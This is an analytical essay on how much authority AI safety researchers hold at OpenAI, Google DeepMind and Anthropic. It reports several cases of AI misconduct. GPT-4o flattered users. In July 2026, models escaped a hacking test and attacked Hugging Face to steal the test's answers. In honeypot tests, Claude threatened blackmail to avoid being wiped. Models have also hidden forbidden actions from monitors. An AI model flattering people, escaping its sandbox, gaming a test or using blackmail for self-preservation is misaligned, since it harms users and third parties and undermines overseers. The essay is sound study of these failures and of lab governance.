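A later update to GPT-4o is the best available test of the argument, because the people who had doubts about it worked on the product itself. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

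OpenAI post-trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

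Before one launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had in-house experts try the model, and ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model, but some of the experts said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials outweigh the experts' concerns.

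The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. If people tend to reward flattery, that training would make the model more flattering, and the flattery would then improve its trial results. The experts were the only check without this bias.

OpenAI described them as experienced model designers who knew its rules for model behaviour thoroughly. If improving the product brought authority, they should have had a good deal of it. The company consulted them and discussed holding back the update because of their doubts, but then followed the users' view instead.

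OpenAI has a fair defence. The experts were worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. A manager who blocked every release that felt slightly wrong to somebody would release very little. The strictest standard of evidence would be a clear objection from safety staff that management overrode for commercial reasons, and this episode doesn't meet it. But it does show that OpenAI gave quantitative results more weight than expert judgement when the two conflicted.

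Some of OpenAI's other tests could already block a launch, mostly those for direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress, although customers care more about those faults than about most kinds of misuse. It also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Whether a test could block a launch evidently depended more on how severe or embarrassing the possible harm was than on how valuable the work was to the product.

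After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. These changes are a gain for people who study model behaviour, and they came from a public failure. But OpenAI didn't name a person or team that could enforce the promise. If expert testers later stopped the launch of a model that users liked, that would be good evidence that they had gained authority.

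### Who decides under the written rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for the most dangerous capabilities, which cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI still based its decisions on the April 2025 version in August 2026, when it announced that it would revise the framework.

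| Who | Who appoints them | Powers over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Judges the safeguards and recommends release, more testing or more safeguards |
| The chief executive or designee | The board appoints the chief executive | Makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and funds the safeguards |
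| The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board | Reviews decisions and can demand reports; the board can reverse a decision |

The advisory group has no veto and "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so leadership can decide without its participation. Its members serve one-year terms, and the people they advise decide whether to reappoint them. They are also supposed to make their recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Employees outside the group can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which at least makes it harder for a chief executive to misreport what the group thought.

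The strongest check is therefore the board. In September 2024, OpenAI said that the board's safety committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. Altman, one of the committee's first members, left it at that time. This decision right belongs to the directors, so safety staff can use it only if their concerns reach the committee, and in 2022 the directors learned about the release in India from an employee in a corridor.

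New laws have not changed this arrangement. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, but the document refers readers to the 2025 rules for the details of release decisions. The heads of safety systems and preparedness may propose changes to the new framework, as may the general counsel and several other executives, while the legal department oversees the process.

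Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, company councils, including an AGI Safety Council, review and approve the plan for responding when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. The safety team only advises, according to Rohin Shah, and Google's chief executive makes the final decision. On paper, both companies require safety staff to produce evidence before certain releases and leave the decision to people who also answer for the business. Anthropic has its own release rules, which are best considered alongside its wider practice of putting alignment researchers into product training.

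### Advice and thresholds as substitutes for a veto

Neel Nanda thinks safety staff can do a lot without a veto. He told 80,000 Hours that large companies don't behave like a single person with a single goal. Senior people delegate most decisions and rely on advisers for the rest, and disagreements go up to someone who can settle them. The trusted technical advisers he recommends can therefore affect many decisions without formally making any, though the role takes a lot of time away from research.

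Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation organisation METR, is more sceptical. Rob Wiblin told Nanda that, in her view, many machine learning researchers join labs hoping to influence management, but they spend most of their time on research and often aren't skilled at building agreement inside a company. Nanda saw some truth in this and said that people do much better with a plan than by simply joining a lab and hoping.

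Advice also depends on accurate information. Even Murati, then chief technology officer, had to check with a lawyer whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval. An alignment researcher several levels below her would have had little chance of learning that this was in doubt.

Written thresholds are meant to reduce this dependence on personal standing. They create what Nanda calls "managed crises", which he prefers to real crises, in which staff have to find a fix while the problem is holding up a launch and usually produce a shallower one. He also thinks thresholds can make distant risks concrete. Google DeepMind's framework now includes deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. He expects other risks that are still mostly theoretical to become easier to add as evidence for them grows.

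Thresholds have a weakness similar to the one in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, since somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed one and what follows. In an August 2026 letter to Altman, 29 members of Congress wrote that OpenAI had released a model that February that it rated High for hacking, without certain safeguards against the model itself misbehaving (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The company's reason was that the model couldn't act independently for long periods. The 2025 framework partly supports this reading, because it mentions that ability when describing the hacking risk. But it also requires the safeguards for large-scale use inside the company, whether or not the model has that ability. When the wording is ambiguous, the people who make the final decision can choose the less demanding interpretation.

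The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that it wasn't adding much risk. These conditions are sensible, but the provision still makes a threshold less binding under competitive pressure.

### Did the July 2026 incident change who decides?

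Thresholds are meant to give safety staff the benefits of a crisis without the damage. OpenAI had an actual crisis in July 2026, while it was testing its models' hacking skills. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. According to the letter from Congress, the models were loose on the internet for more than four days.

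Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's rules were supposed to require a pause in development. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Then, on 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model that wasn't involved in the attack. It paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls.

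For two weeks, the company had also stopped reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to both the attack and Astra's abilities. The company told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was also increasing the compute for research into how its models reason and act, something the Superalignment team's published results never seem to have achieved.

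The most interesting change for decision rights is that OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about it is false. Detectors now read a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the three teams.

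This counts as authority to stop a training run. It also reverses the usual burden of proof, because the run stops unless somebody can show it is safe, whereas the testers of GPT-4o in 2025 would have had to show the model was unsafe. But the right is narrow, because safety staff share it with two other groups, it applies only to activity the system has flagged, and it gives them no say over whether a finished model goes on sale.

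The rule also depends on earlier technical work. The detectors belong to the same family of methods as Google DeepMind's probes, and OpenAI had used them against misuse in GPT-5.6 before it expanded its monitoring of training. Nanda had predicted something like this when he argued that a monitor built for one purpose is easy to extend to another. Without a working monitor, OpenAI might have responded to the attack only by promising better security. But it might not have accepted a system that adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it monitors if the attack had not happened.

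Over the same weeks, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI incident database entry dated 16 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* pointed out that this puts the analysis next to the engineering, and that plenty of security organisations have made the same move and called it an improvement. But OpenAI lost a named team that was responsible for saying when a model was too dangerous, and that people inside and outside the company could hold to account. Although the team never formally had the final say, a team with a name and a leader can disagree more visibly than specialists scattered across several product groups.

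OpenAI could still reach an unwelcome conclusion without the team. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. It judged the safeguards sufficient for release and reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for help with hacking, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July attack, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted forbidden systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

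OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said that the model might be Critical. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still only planning the update. OpenAI's defence is that it set stricter requirements as it went along, delayed work that didn't meet them and tested the results. Critics can reply that the same company wrote the standard, applied it and decided that it had passed, all within a month.

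The threshold delayed a commercially important model, which no earlier objection at OpenAI had done. But the company described the pause in its posts as its own decision and didn't name anyone who had asked for it, so a safety team may have insisted on it or Altman may have ordered it. Congress was also asking questions, and another breakout would have been very expensive. An incident that frightens the chief executive can lead to a pause even if safety staff have no more authority than before, and OpenAI can relax the alarm rule as easily as it introduced it.

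## Leaving as pressure: the 2024 departures from OpenAI

Safety researchers who can't stop a release can still threaten to resign, but they can no longer make that threat once they leave. By then the company has already lost them, so a concession helps it only by bringing them back or persuading others to stay.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about a problem often go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

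Leaving also puts more pressure on a company when many people do it together. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, and Altman was back within five days of being fired. In 2024 the company's safety researchers left one or two at a time, over about eight months.

### Who left, and the reasons they gave

| Who | Left in 2024 | Work at OpenAI | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
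| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Governance researcher | Had lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly |
| Ilya Sutskever | May | Chief scientist, co-led Superalignment | No complaint; said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI |
| Jan Leike | May | Head of alignment, co-led Superalignment | Disagreed with the leaders about priorities; his team was short of compute |
| John Schulman | August | Co-founder, co-led post-training, then headed alignment science | Wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on work |
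| Miles Brundage | October | Led AGI Readiness | Wanted more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish |
| Lilian Weng | November | Head of safety systems | No public complaint about safety |

Others left with less publicity. Cullen O'Keefe of the governance team quit in the spring. Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked with Leike and Sutskever on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, had left by late August. Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov had also left by then. OpenAI also fired two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

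In the best-known estimate of the losses, Kokotajlo said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He had quit in April, so he must have learned of the later departures from public announcements or from friends still there. The people named above who had left by August, together with the second researcher OpenAI fired, total 14, which is the difference between his two figures. Kokotajlo may have counted different people, but the match makes his estimate believable.

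Kokotajlo's estimate seems plausible but is hard to interpret. It covers people concerned with future systems, not those who worked on the safety of current models. He also said that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, so if his figures are right, AGI safety staff fell from roughly 4 per cent of the company to 1 per cent.

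### Leike and Schulman

Leike raised his concerns in writing with members of the board before he resigned. His name was missing from the letter in which staff threatened to leave with Altman, according to Fast Company Middle East. When he resigned, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

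He ended by telling the people who were staying that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He was trying to use his exit to strengthen their voice.

Schulman also left for Anthropic less than three months later, but he gave a different account. He wrote that he wasn't leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that "company leaders have been very committed to investing in this area". He had co-led the post-training team, which prepared models for ChatGPT and for outside developers. After Leike left, OpenAI had named Schulman head of alignment science and given him a seat on its new safety committee, according to NBC DFW.

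Someone who believes that useful work brings influence could see this contrast as strong evidence. Both men had worked on InstructGPT, so both had improved OpenAI's products. By 2024, though, the next release depended on Schulman's group but not on Leike's. Schulman felt supported, while Leike, whose work the company might need later, did not.

But Schulman was also a co-founder, and he had led alignment science for less than three months, when OpenAI badly needed to show that it still cared about alignment. If its leaders were generous to him because Leike had just embarrassed them, then Leike's exit helped the people who stayed. Schulman gave no staff or compute figures that would show whether the leaders were generous.

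His reasons also count against the usefulness argument in one respect. He held about as commercially important a position as a safety-minded researcher could hope for, and he left it to do hands-on alignment work. Whatever influence the position gave him, it evidently didn't let him do the job he wanted. After only five months at Anthropic, he joined a new company founded by Mira Murati, who had also left OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*). His move to Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that he thought it treated safety researchers better.

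### The price of criticism

Some leavers said little because speaking could have cost them a lot of money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes reporting by Kelsey Piper of Vox that they couldn't even acknowledge that the agreement existed. The exit documents also allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity, the stake in the company that employees had already earned.

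Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. In a forum exchange with simeon c, who was thinking of raising money to compensate him, he estimated the equity he was giving up had been at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* valued the equity at about $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, but he was free to say what he thought of the company.

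Under these terms, people who criticized the company when they left could lose a great deal, so we can infer very little from the silence of those who left before the terms changed. Sutskever wrote his friendly message during that period, whatever his reasons. Schulman, Brundage and Weng left later, when it was safer to complain, so their statements deserve more weight. Even so, people who leave on good terms may want to work with former colleagues again, and anyone who still holds equity benefits if the company does well.

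After Vox's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. On 23 May, about a week after the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo should have kept his. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI didn't name these people, but senior staff seem the most likely to have negotiated such terms.

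Outsiders still couldn't tell which former employees were free to talk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that few had publicly confirmed their release. It compared them to companies that may receive secret government demands for customer data. Some of those companies post a notice saying they have never received one, and take it down if one arrives.

### What OpenAI conceded

The clearest change was that OpenAI dropped the exit terms. This protected current staff as well as those who had left, and it made later resignations more informative. But OpenAI acted after press reports and complaints from employees, and there is no sign that it was trying to keep a particular safety researcher. Employees who stayed and objected probably deserve much of the credit.

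OpenAI also set up its Safety and Security Committee within two weeks of Leike's resignation. Its members were Altman, other directors and five senior staff, including Schulman, Weng and Aleksander Mądry, who led the Preparedness team. The committee could only advise the full board, though creating it looked like a concession to safety staff. By April 2025 only two of the five staff members, the head of security and the new chief scientist, still had the same or similar jobs, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. OpenAI had moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person at OpenAI in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

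OpenAI made Brundage a more unusual offer of funding, compute credits and early access to models for his work outside the company, according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might reduce his independence or appear to. Meanwhile, OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team, which could have continued his work inside the company, and distributed its members among other groups.

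In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. They wanted protection from retaliation, ways to raise concerns anonymously, and a culture of open criticism. In Hirschman's terms, they were trying to make voice easier, so that people could object without having to quit. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged. The criticism is fair, although confidentiality agreements like those they were protesting would explain some of the missing detail.

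OpenAI's rivals gained people with rare skills. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, Schulman and Weng later joined Murati's company, and Sutskever started his own, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI went on closing and rearranging safety teams over the next two years, although losing such people to competitors should in principle make management more careful with those who remain. It could already run RLHF without the people who invented it.

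The departures may also have made it harder for anyone left to object. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized", and that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most people there believe. If 14 of the 30 people most worried about a risk leave, the remaining 16 look more eccentric. Hirschman feared this effect. Kokotajlo, who was one of the 14, still wished he had left earlier.

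### Protest or giving up?

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), the law professor Peter Salib argued that the departures were themselves a warning sign. He reasoned that OpenAI had the best models to study and immense resources, so people who thought AI was deadly dangerous would leave only if the company had clearly given up on safety. He also pointed out that if their safety work had become obsolete, Leike and Sutskever could have had well-paid jobs making models more capable.

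Salib is right that the two of them had options, but those options make their exits a weaker signal. Leike could continue alignment research at Anthropic, which had strong models of its own, so to leave OpenAI he needed only to think that he would get more done elsewhere. Kokotajlo's exit was a stronger signal because he was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth.

Some people in the AI safety community think hardly anyone left OpenAI in protest at its safety policies, and most left because staying had become unworkable. Others reply that around half a dozen people criticised the company's attitude to risk as they left, some very openly. Of the six in the table, Kokotajlo and Leike plainly protested. Brundage is a mixed case. He complained about limits on publishing and about corner-cutting across the industry, but he showed Altman a draft of his statement and encouraged others to work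 at OpenAI. He also thought people dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from inside a company, so leaving was partly a way to be heard.

The other three made no complaint, and most of the less prominent researchers' reasons are unknown. Kokotajlo saw no coordination in their departures and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". The sceptics are therefore roughly right about the numbers. But Leike's case shows that the two explanations can overlap, because the shortage of compute that made his work unworkable was also one of his complaints.

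One former OpenAI researcher said that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but dislike of its safety policies wasn't. If the policies had been the reason, this researcher would have checked them first and made specific objections internally. People who distrust the leaders have less reason to raise objections internally, since they don't expect an honest response. Altman seems to accept that the problem was partly personal. He explained the departure of so many safety researchers by saying that his "vibes" don't fit traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

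If most people left because they couldn't do their work, their departures resulted from having little influence and weren't an attempt to gain more. None of the six publicly named a concession that would have kept them. The public record is also biased towards failure, because if a researcher privately threatened to resign in 2024 and OpenAI gave way, the researcher stayed and nobody outside heard about it. The departures therefore show that some people couldn't get what they wanted, but not how often threatening to leave worked.

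### Later losses and closures

Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left. He described the industry as stuck in a "really bad equilibrium", in which even a responsible lab has to hurry because others can cut corners (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, pressure on one company has limited effect. Adler hoped that labs would be candid about the regulation needed.

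That April, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over Preparedness from Mądry, said he had given up the post to become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI. In February 2026 the company closed its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam had left by August, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report that it disbanded Preparedness in July 2026. It told The Next Web that its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now do this work, so the disagreement is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

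In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The company called it a "breach of trust", while the three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). If the allegation is true, the researchers had tried to enlist outsiders while keeping their jobs, and OpenAI was willing to lose them for it.

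David Robinson resigned at about the same time. He had written the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, so his work, unlike Superalignment's, was tied to releases. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's case counts against the idea that doing work a company needs for every release gives someone much control over the pace of releases.

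Anthropic has lost people too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). That September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, but told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared the race would force it to.

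Two senior safety researchers then backed parts of Coxon's statement while keeping their jobs. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Both publicly raised the kind of concerns that people leaving OpenAI had once risked their equity to raise.

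Staff have also acted together without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training partly in response. The letter's effect is hard to judge because the models' break-ins at other companies that summer would have given managers enough reason to pause. But the signatories were still employees, so they could threaten to leave if the companies returned to their old pace.

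## Anthropic: alignment researchers inside product training

Anthropic regularly involves its alignment researchers in making Claude, its family of AI models, while OpenAI has repeatedly moved its safety staff between separate teams and ordinary research groups. If integration brings influence, we should see it at Anthropic. But its founders' concern about AI risk could also explain a well-placed safety team.

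### Who shapes Claude's behaviour

According to its own page, *Alignment*, Anthropic's alignment team develops the methods, data and practice tasks used to train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and works out what character Claude should have. It also tests whether models stay honest and harmless under many different conditions.

Anthropic describes that character mainly in Claude's constitution, about 20,000 words on the values it wants the model to have. Amanda Askell, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, now heads Anthropic's work on personality alignment. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), she discussed how the company uses the constitution to train Claude, both by imitation of good answers and by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the document a crucial part of training but says Claude may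 not always live up to it.

Whoever writes Claude's constitution has authority over how the product behaves. Askell told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring for someone. A product manager who wanted a more flattering Claude would have to change that part of the constitution or ignore it.

Researchers also assess each model's alignment. Claude 4, released in May 2025, was the first family they assessed during training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a further review before the company uses a new model internally.

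### Who signs off

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out how the company handles decisions about catastrophic risk. Staff with the relevant expertise assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes in redacted form every three to six months. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with any development or release that depends on it.

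The board normally hears about the decision afterwards. So does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. The two have to approve a report only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose.

Formally, the Responsible Scaling Officer has more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or Google DeepMind's safety team, both of which only advise. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts and oversees whether the policy gets enough resources. The procedures have no rule for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

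But nobody earned the Responsible Scaling Officer's power by doing safety research that was useful to the product. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who already had plenty of influence. The alignment researchers give the officer evidence but have no vote.

Anthropic's alignment researchers have better ways to object than OpenAI's staff had in 2023. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and everyone with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted one, so objectors can check the evidence. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Clauses of that kind kept some former OpenAI employees quiet.

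### From a failed test to production training

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published tests that put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works as an email agent and learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair. The assessment of Claude 4 during training had already found the same kind of behaviour. Anthropic released Claude 4 anyway, disclosed the problem and began trying to fix it in later models.

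*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair. Its co-authors include Askell and Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024.

The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's rewards might have encouraged it by accident, bad habits might have spread from training in other skills, or the safety training might have left gaps. They concluded that gaps were mostly to blame. The great majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, without any examples of the model using tools to act on its own. That had been enough for a chatbot, but as an agent Claude encountered situations the training hadn't covered. It seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about rogue AI. In one of the tests, the model misbehaved more often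 when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

So the move into agents had outrun the safety training, although alignment researchers were already taking part in training at the time.

The researchers ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it. The main measure was how often a model misbehaved in three "honeypots", made-up situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

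The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on situations like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of these situations, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. The result was even worse when they instead chose responses with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training, because that model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

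Next they had the model write the responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training on the responses. The new responses were more likely to explain why blackmail or sabotage would be wrong, and the rate of misbehaviour fell sharply.

The most efficient data was very different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice, for instance on how to arbitrate a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude wrote the questions from sections of the constitution, answered them, and rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

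| Extra training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehaviour in the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of test-like situations in which the model resists | 15% |
| A similar amount, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing dilemmas | about 1% |
| The advice data without the final rewriting | 19% |

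The advice data did as well as the largest set of test-like situations, though it contained only about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated alignment test. That result matters more, because a model can learn to pass three honeypots without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably, using the same method as its original training on books and websites. Its blackmail rate in the test fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety-training conversations also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools.

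Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests, so the adoption step holds here. The alignment researchers didn't need customers to ask for the fix, because their own audit found the fault and they already worked on the part of training that needed to change. The Google DeepMind researchers who designed probes for Gemini, by contrast, needed a separate group to change the code that serves the model. Anthropic's managers also had little reason to resist, since the fix took very little extra training data and companies that let Claude read their email presumably prefer a model that won't blackmail their employees.

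Two releases show the limits of the researchers' authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on situations resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues now regard this approach as risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much, but they reached that conclusion after customers were already using both models.

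The alignment researchers also can't fix everything by adding better examples. A growing share of training consists of tasks that teach skills such as coding, and the mix changes quickly. Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. To prevent that, someone has to make the rewards consistent with the constitution throughout training, including the parts that other researchers design.

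### Conviction came before the product

People who cared about safety had authority over Anthropic before it had a product to improve, the reverse of the order in the usefulness argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016. He and several former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, after his dispute with Altman over the Microsoft deal.

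Recruitment also gives safety some bargaining power at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky says many of the company's best people joined because they want it to pay for safety, which means alignment researchers have allies in other departments. Because Anthropic depends on those people, safety would have this bargaining power even if the alignment team's methods had never improved Claude.

Interpretability is the clearest case of Anthropic funding a team whose work had no product use. Its researchers were publishing by 2021, well before the company released Claude. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand fully how neural networks work, a long-term project. In the past year, it has turned towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

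Even this turn had little to do with customers. Lindsey's reasons are that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to hide forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better at this than its predecessors, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss more. The team has become more useful to Anthropic by helping with its safety problems, and it could do so because the company had paid for years of work with no immediate use.

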